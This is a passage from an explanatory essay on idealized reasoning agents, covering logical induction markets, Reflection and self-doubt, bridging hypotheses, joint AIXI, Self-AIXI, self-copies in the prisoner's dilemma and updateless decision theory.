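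This problem affects Kosoy and Appel less, because they use sets on the grounds that the world is too complicated to model completely. They can make Low, Fair and High each a set with a single member, give them ordinary weights, and learn about the coin as a Bayesian would. Inertia then affects only what they chose to leave open. In the traffic example, 70 percent of residents' trips might be to the beach every day for years. An algorithm whose hypotheses all leave the split open would never use this regularity. If its class also included hypotheses that fix the split, Appel and Kosoy's definition of regret would require it to do about as well as the best guarantee of any true hypothesis. Like an ordinary Bayesian, the agent can benefit from a regularity only if some hypothesis describes it, but that hypothesis does not have to describe everything else.

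### Uncertainty about what follows

Credal sets don't help a reasoner who has the right theory but can't work out its consequences. In their MIRI essay, Demski and Garrabrant call uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply "logical uncertainty". The natural Bayesian treatment would put a prior on mathematical statements and update it whenever someone proves one, but no computable prior can be consistent with all the theorems.

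The reason is Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In J. Barkley Rosser's form, the theorem implies that no computer program can decide every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms. Suppose a program could calculate a probability for every sentence, with the probabilities obeying the usual laws and every axiom having probability 1. One could then go through the sentences in order and keep either the sentence or its negation, choosing one that has positive probability together with everything kept so far, as at least one of them always does. This would produce a computable list that decides every sentence and never contradicts the axioms, which the theorem rules out.

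Any computable prior must therefore give weight to impossible cases, such as a world in which 8,051 is prime. Demski and Garrabrant call this a failure of realizability, since such a prior "doesn't even contain a single correct hypothesis". They add that updating on more and more proofs makes the reasoner's beliefs swing wildly.

A small example shows how the swings can arise. Suppose a reasoner gives a conjecture a credence of 1/2. A colleague has a supply of theorems that the reasoner hasn't proved and gives a credence of 1/2 each, independently of the conjecture. If X is one of them, "the conjecture implies X" is also a theorem, because any statement implies a true one. The colleague proves only this implication. The reasoner eliminates the cases in which the conjecture is true and X is false, and the credence in the conjecture falls to 1/3. The colleague then proves that the negation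 of the conjecture implies another of the theorems, Y, and the credence returns to 1/2. By choosing what to prove, the colleague can push the credence up and down forever without providing any real evidence. Demski and Garrabrant say that a carefully designed prior over a restricted subject can avoid this problem, but human mathematicians seem to manage without one.

### A market in mathematical sentences

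Dutch book arguments don't give a limited reasoner a rule it can follow. Anyone who has proved more theorems can offer it bets it is sure to lose, so it can't be immune to every Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues require immunity only to bettors who are also limited.

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a market that is open every day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. A separate process lists more and more proved sentences over time. An efficient trader is a program that runs in polynomial time and decides what to buy and sell each day. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. Each day, these possible losses and winnings are calculated using every value of its open bets that the proofs so far still allow. The prices satisfy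 the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader can exploit them.

The main theorem of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is that for any process that lists proved sentences, some computable sequence of prices meets this criterion. The algorithm searches for prices at which the traders' orders cancel. Suppose that at a price of p, one trader wants to buy 0.8 − p shares in a sentence and another wants to buy 3 × (0.4 − p), where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.5, the first buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3. Such a price always exists if traders change their orders continuously as prices change, the same condition that gave the mapmaker an accurate forecast when the road builders reacted gradually. The algorithm lists all the efficient traders, brings in more of them each day, and combines them into a single "supertrader".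 Limits on losses stop bad traders from dominating it.

The traders serve as hypotheses, but none of them needs a prior over all of mathematics. One trader might bet only that even numbers above 2 are not prime. Because this is true, the trader makes money until the prices reflect it.

### What the criterion implies

One can derive the main properties of these prices by describing a trader who would get rich if they failed.

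Suppose the price of a sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6. A trader could buy one share whenever it was low and sell it whenever it was high, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. The trader would exploit the market, so the price can't keep swinging this way forever. The price of every sentence therefore converges, even if nobody can ever prove or refute the sentence.

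Prices can also be high before proofs are found. A computer might quickly generate a list of theorems whose proofs get longer and longer. If the prices of new theorems on the list kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share at a time, wait for the proof and make at least 10 cents on each. The market must therefore eventually give new theorems on the list a high price as soon as they appear, perhaps centuries before anyone proves them.

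A similar argument gives a form of calibration for the earlier claims that digit number 10, 100, 1,000 and so on of π is even. If about half of these digits are even, and no efficient method can pick out the even ones better than chance, the prices of the claims approach 1/2, because a trader could profit from any lasting departure from that value. A logically omniscient Bayesian could never give these claims a probability of 1/2, because it would know every digit.

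All these properties concern the long run. One could replace the first billion days of prices with random numbers and still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can win only a limited amount in that time. No program can bound, for every sentence, how long its price will take to settle. With such a program, one could calculate the final prices to any accuracy. But the final prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem probability 1, and Gödel's theorem rules out a computable assignment of that kind. The algorithm also has to run the traders on its list, so it takes more computing time than any one of them.

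### Whether the bets do any work

In the comments on *Reflective Bayesianism*, the commenter who had questioned the value of Dutch books used logical induction as a further example. The commenter argued that we think it reasonable to demand immunity to polynomial-time traders because we have an algorithm that achieves it. In the commenter's view, someone first had to find out what a limited reasoner can know, and they could have studied that question just as well without mentioning bets.

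Demski answered that, without the criterion, the algorithm's good behaviour would be "a disorganized mess of properties", and people would rightly ask what those properties had in common. Demski accepted that philosophers now tend to prefer accuracy arguments to betting arguments, but considered logical induction strong evidence that Dutch books are an important organizing principle.

Demski has the better case about the properties, because convergence, early recognition of theorems and calibration look unrelated, yet each follows from the same criterion in a few lines. But the commenter is right that the idea of a bet gives no reason to choose polynomial time.

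The traders' computing power has to be limited, though. A trader that could calculate tomorrow's prices could trade on the sentence "tomorrow's price of this sentence will be below 1/2". If the price will be below 1/2, the sentence is true and the trader buys. If not, the sentence is false and the trader sells. Either way it gains at least 50 cents, and it can repeat this with a new sentence each time the last one pays out. No computable market can withstand every computable trader, because any price it gives such a sentence makes the sentence turn out the other way.

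## Beliefs about one's own place in the world and one's own future reasoning

A reasoner can be certain of the true theory of the world and still not know who they are in it. David Lewis gave an extreme example in 1979. Two gods live in the same world and know every fact about it. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither god knows which of the two he is.

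The two gods already know every fact about their world, so they have no further facts about it to learn. Each gives probability 1 to the true world, which leaves no other worlds to eliminate by Bayes' rule. Lewis concluded that some beliefs are about one's place in the world, not about which world is actual. To represent them, a reasoner needs finer possibilities, each a world with one person and one moment marked in it. A god could give probability 1/2 to each of the two marked versions of his world, and he would become certain which god he was when he saw manna leave his hand.

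Realizability therefore requires each hypothesis to specify whose observations it predicts. The gods' complete description of the world doesn't do this, so it gives no likelihood for "I see manna" until a god adds which mountain he is on.

### Bridging hypotheses

In their MIRI essay, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent could separately represent what it knows about itself by introspection, what the universe might be like, and a *bridging hypothesis* that connects the two.

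Suppose a robot knows everything that happens in a building with 1,000 cameras, but not which camera supplies its own images. It has 1,000 bridging hypotheses, one for each camera, and gives them equal weight. If its image shows a red door, and 50 of the cameras face red doors, the hypotheses for those 50 cameras each rise to a probability of 1/50. The log-loss bound implies that the robot's total log loss can never exceed that of a robot that knew its camera from the start by more than ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

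The bound holds only if the true bridging hypothesis is on the list. If the images reach the robot ten seconds late and it considers only live feeds, all 1,000 bridging hypotheses are false. The robot will keep mispredicting what it sees, although it is right about everything in the building.

For a real agent, even writing down the list is hard, because a physical description of the universe mentions particles and fields, and none of them is labelled as an observation. Demski and Garrabrant quote Caspar Oesterheld, who calls this a "type mismatch" between mental and physical things. They also doubt that bridging hypotheses are the right structure, since babies don't seem to learn by first describing the universe from outside and then finding themselves in it. An agent with several copies must also decide how the number of copies should affect its probabilities.

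### Joint AIXI

Hutter's AIXI needs no bridging hypothesis because every world it considers already has a place for the agent's actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to simulate the player. None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that can overwrite its policy.

The most direct correction is to make the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Write its history as a single sequence in which actions alternate with observations (including rewards), and apply the universal prior M to the whole. After history h and action a, the probability of observation e is

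M(h a e) / M(h a)

Wyeth and Hutter call an agent that plans with these forecasts *joint AIXI*. Other researchers had usually assumed without proof that it would fail.

Joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses. In the first, the agent presses the left button 90 percent of the time and gets a reward every day. In the second, it presses the right button 90 percent of the time and never gets a reward. When joint AIXI considers pressing left, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis, and therefore of a reward, to 0.9. When it considers pressing right, that probability falls to 0.1. Joint AIXI therefore prefers the left button, though the button doesn't affect the reward in either hypothesis. AIXI learns about the environment only from its observations, so it would assign a reward a probability of 0.5 whichever button it considered.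 Philosophers call joint AIXI's way of judging actions evidential decision theory, whereas causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about.

Like AIXI, joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its actual behaviour lies outside its hypothesis space. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about this behaviour, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks the agent's actions, and studied whether the agent would still predict its observations correctly.

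Their negative theorem uses what they call the simplest possible environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's forecasts give to the whole series of rewards tends to zero, so its total log loss on the rewards grows without limit. The log-loss bound prevents this for AIXI, which gives this environment a positive weight. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must predict the actions too, so the bound limits its combined loss on actions and rewards but not its loss on the rewards alone.

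The positive theorem concerns the rescaled version of M, in which the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1. This version's forecast of the next observation converges to the correct one in every deterministic environment that joint AIXI considers, whatever the actions, as long as the environment keeps responding. The copying environment is deterministic, so both theorems apply to the same adversarial sequence. Together they show that the unscaled version goes wrong because its probability that no further symbol will ever appear does not converge to zero, even though its probability for the wrong reward does.

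Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI would behave when choosing its own actions, since it may never produce the adversary's sequence. The positive theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not cover environments that involve chance. Even if joint AIXI perfectly forecast the results of the actions it takes, it would not learn from this whether other actions are better, as the two-lever example showed. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a variant that reweights its hypotheses only by how well they predicted the observations. This variant's forecasts can never be worse than AIXI's by more than a fixed amount, so it keeps AIXI's guarantee in the copying environment.

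### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by working out its best action in every possible situation. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this planning with prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has one mixture over environments, which it updates on its observations, and another over policies it might be following, which it updates on its own actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then act as the second mixture predicts.

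Suppose the left of two doors leads to $8 and the right one to a choice between $10 and nothing. AIXI goes right, because it plans to take the $10. Self-AIXI has to predict what it would do. If it gives equal weight to "I always take the larger sum" and "I choose at random", it expects to take the $10 with probability 3/4. The right door is then worth only $7.50, so it goes left. Now suppose it then faces a different choice between two sums and takes the larger. This doubles the odds of the first hypothesis and raises the probability of taking the $10 to 5/6. The right door is now worth $8.33, so Self-AIXI goes right the next time it meets the doors.

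The agent learns to expect further small improvements by watching itself make them. Wyeth and colleagues think this arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. Catt and colleagues tested simplified versions that a computer can run and found that self-prediction did better than planning in three environments and equally well in two.

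Catt and colleagues also offered a proof that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. The proof requires Self-AIXI's actual policy to be among the policies it considers, which is the grain of truth problem for a single agent. Adding the missing policy doesn't obviously solve the problem, because the addition changes the agent's predictions about itself and may change its policy. Catt and colleagues left the choice of a suitable set of policies for later work, and Wyeth and colleagues supplied one in 2025 using reflective oracles.

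The proof also needed a condition on how the agent's performance varies after actions it would not normally take, which Catt and colleagues conjectured but did not prove. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repeats Wyeth's criticism that some of the proof's assumptions are unjustified. It suggests that Self-AIXI occasionally take a random action, and derives without those assumptions a guarantee of approximately optimal long-run behaviour.

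### Recognizing a copy of oneself

Self-AIXI learns about its policy from its own actions, but it learns nothing about its environment from them. This is a disadvantage if the environment contains another agent running the same program. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues return to a single mixture of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its observations, and the agent updates on both.

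| Agent | What its hypotheses describe | What its own actions are evidence about | Does it consider its actual policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | the environment | nothing | no |
| Joint AIXI | actions and observations together | itself and the environment | no |
| Self-AIXI | environment and policy, separately | itself | yes, with a reflective oracle |
| Embedded agent | actions and observations together | itself and the environment | yes, with a suitable oracle |

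Realizability requires the agent's prior to include the true environment, which in an ordinary problem is the same whatever prior the agent starts with. But when the agent reasons about the whole universe, the truth includes the agent itself, whose actions depend on its prior. Changing the prior can therefore change which hypothesis the prior must include.

Meulemans and colleagues solve this in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*. The inductor answers questions about the agent's own mixture, such as whether the probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds 0.3. The mixture is an average over programs that may consult the same inductor, and they prove that a consistent set of answers exists. The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's method than a reflective oracle is, because it gives no weight to outputs that a program never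 produces, whereas a reflective oracle can assign that missing probability arbitrarily. However, with the inductor, all agents must use the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

With either device, the true universe has positive weight, and the agent's forecasts of its actions and observations converge to the truth. The mixture must also give every action some probability, because the agent has to consider what would follow from actions it won't take.

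The effect on behaviour is clearest in the prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's version, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Two identical agents play it repeatedly but care only about the current round, and they don't know they are identical. Each initially assigns some probability to the other following exactly the same policy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a prior.

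If the other player is a copy, cooperating is evidence that both will cooperate, and it earns 2 points instead of 1. If the other player is independent, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Each agent therefore cooperates when it is more than 50 percent confident that it is playing a copy.

Suppose this confidence starts at 10 percent, so both defect. Their identical moves then count as evidence that they are copies. This evidence is stronger if an independent player would have been less likely to defect every time. Suppose permanent defection has 5 percent of the prior weight on policies, and each round rules out half of the remaining weight on other policies because that half would have cooperated. After four rounds, 11 percent of the total weight is left. The agents' confidence that they are copies has risen to just over 50 percent, and they cooperate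 from the fifth round on. If permanent defection has 20 percent of the prior weight instead, their confidence never exceeds 36 percent and they defect forever.

In both cases, the truth is among the agents' hypotheses and their forecasts become accurate, but whether they cooperate depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring short programs supports cooperation, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that Solomonoff's weighting always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment.

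A causal decision theorist would still object to cooperating. The other agent chooses without seeing this round's move, so defecting gains a point whatever the other does. More accurate forecasts can't settle this dispute, because both sides can accept the same forecasts but disagree about how to use them.

### Van Fraassen's Reflection principle

Predicting one's own beliefs raises the question of how far to trust them. In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection. If P₀ stands for a person's present probabilities and P₁ for their probabilities at some later time, then for any claim A,

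P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

In words, if I suppose that I will later give A a probability of r, then on that supposition I should give it a probability of r now. So my present probability must equal the average of the probabilities I might have later, weighted by how likely I think each one is. The observer with the hypotheses Low, Fair and High satisfies this. Before any flips, the observer gives the second flip a 1/2 chance of landing heads. The first flip will change this to 7/12 or 5/12 with equal probability, and these average to 1/2.

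The Reflection principle seems wrong when people expect their judgment to fail. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sorts the counterexamples into six kinds. In David Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it should not already be 99 percent confident that they can fly. In William Talbott's example, a person eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget this meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection would require them to be only 10 percent confident now that they are eating spaghetti.

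Frank Arntzenius gave an example in which a person loses certainty without forgetting anything. Monks flip a coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace the memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. A traveller on the mountain path should be certain of the route, but after arriving will give it a probability of only 1/2, because the traveller will have accurate memories but no way to tell that they are genuine.

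In Patrick Maher's example, you are 90 percent sure that the magician Persi knows how a coin landed, and you know that he will completely convince you of whatever he reports. In an example based on Luc Bovens's work, a small-town scientist believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists justifiably come to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs adds the example of an agnostic who is considering a university whose professors think people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects to leave it 90 percent confident that God exists.

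Van Fraassen supported Reflection with a Dutch book argument. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that you will take the drug LSQ tomorrow, and you now think that even if you take it, there is only a 1 percent chance that you will be able to fly. You sell a bookmaker a ticket for 1 cent. It pays $1 if you can fly, and the sale is cancelled if you don't take the drug. If you do take it, you will be willing to buy the ticket back for 99 cents, losing 98 cents overall. The bookmaker also bets you 49 cents at even odds that you won't take the drug, so you lose 49 cents whether you take it or not.

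Briggs argues that this loss doesn't reveal an incoherence in your present beliefs. The test is whether the bets those beliefs recommend would lose in every possible world, as they would if the beliefs violated the laws of probability. The two bets you accept today would not always lose, because you win 50 cents on them if you take the drug and can't fly. The certain loss appears only when you add the third bet, which you will make only if the drug has changed your mind. Briggs calls the underlying condition *self-doubt*, the suspicion that one is or will be incoherent, and considers it entirely reasonable in someone who might be drugged.

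Christensen had concluded more broadly that bets made at different times show nothing, because a person's beliefs at two times need not agree any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs rejects this because planning requires some agreement between one's present and future selves. Briggs holds that a person is incoherent if they plan to depart from Bayes' rule, but not if they merely fear that they will.

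Briggs proves that Reflection does hold for people who are certain that their future evidence will be true and that they will update on it by Bayes' rule. Anyone else should correct for the error they expect:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the average amount by which r would exceed the probability that the later evidence supports. Persi will convince you completely, so r is 1. There is a 90 percent chance that he knows how the coin landed, and a 5 percent chance that he doesn't know but will guess correctly. You should therefore give heads a probability of 0.95 if you suppose he will convince you of it, and D is 0.05. For the scientist, D is zero if she expects true evidence that is not misleading and will respond to it correctly. Briggs accepts that in that case she should lower her confidence now.

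A Bayesian can satisfy Reflection and still be badly wrong. Demski's reasoner with two coins expects its probabilities to improve in the future, but that expectation comes from a prior that leaves out the fair coin.

Briggs's proof also assumes that people can reasonably be certain that Bayes' rule is the right way to update, which a reflective Bayesian has to establish. But trust in one's future beliefs doesn't always depend on Bayes' rule. Someone about to run a reliable factoring program should trust the credence they will have afterwards, even though the change won't be a Bayesian update.

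Demski and Garrabrant write in the MIRI essay that long-term planning requires this sort of trust in future selves who have learned a great deal. Bayesian updating is the main known way to keep an agent's actions on Monday from working against its actions on Tuesday. Agents with limited computing power need other kinds of update, such as the price changes in logical induction. Demski and Garrabrant warn that non-Bayesian agents tend to get into "wars with their future selves".

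### Would an updateless agent want to change itself?

An agent can avoid such conflicts by making all its decisions from a single point of view. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, uses its prior to choose a policy, a rule for what to do after every possible observation. It then follows that policy rather than choosing again with its updated probabilities.

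*Reflective Bayesianism* examines an argument that a UDT agent would never want to modify itself. The agent takes the actions that are optimal according to its prior. It can evaluate any alternative policy by sampling possible histories from that prior and averaging the results. No alternative can have a higher average than the policy it selects, so it has no reason to become a different kind of agent. Demski thinks most people who worked on UDT probably believed something like this at some point.

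The argument has three mistakes, all of which matter only for an agent that doesn't know every consequence of its beliefs. The first is to confuse what the agent will do with what it expects to do. If choosing well tomorrow requires a long calculation, the agent may not know today what it will choose. It may commit to a decent option to be sure of getting it, which lowers its actual reward but raises the reward it expects. Self-AIXI was in a similar position when it took the $8 because it didn't trust itself to pick $10 over nothing.

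The second mistake is to confuse an option's average value over histories sampled from the agent's prior with the agent's own estimate of its value. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if 8,051 is composite. If the prior is consistent, 8,051 is 83 × 97 in every sampled history, so the ticket's average value is $1. An agent that hasn't done the arithmetic and gives the claim a credence of 0.7 values the ticket at 70 cents and would rather have 80 cents in cash. "Optimal according to its prior" refers to the average over histories, but the agent's preferences depend on its own estimate.

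The third mistake is to assume that alternative policies have no additional information about the world. The empiricist believes this too, and the factoring program is again a counterexample. On an even-odds $1 bet about 8,051, the agent expects to gain 40 cents by relying on its credence of 0.7, but 95 cents by becoming an agent that first spends 5 cents running the program. It can therefore prefer to become an agent that thinks for longer, even if that agent ends up with an entirely different policy.

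Demski adds that agents can want to change their values. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. This shows why agents tend to resist arbitrary changes to their values, but Bayesian reasoning does not require them to think their present values are the best ones to have. Someone with a vindictive streak could welcome a pill that removed it without being inconsistent.
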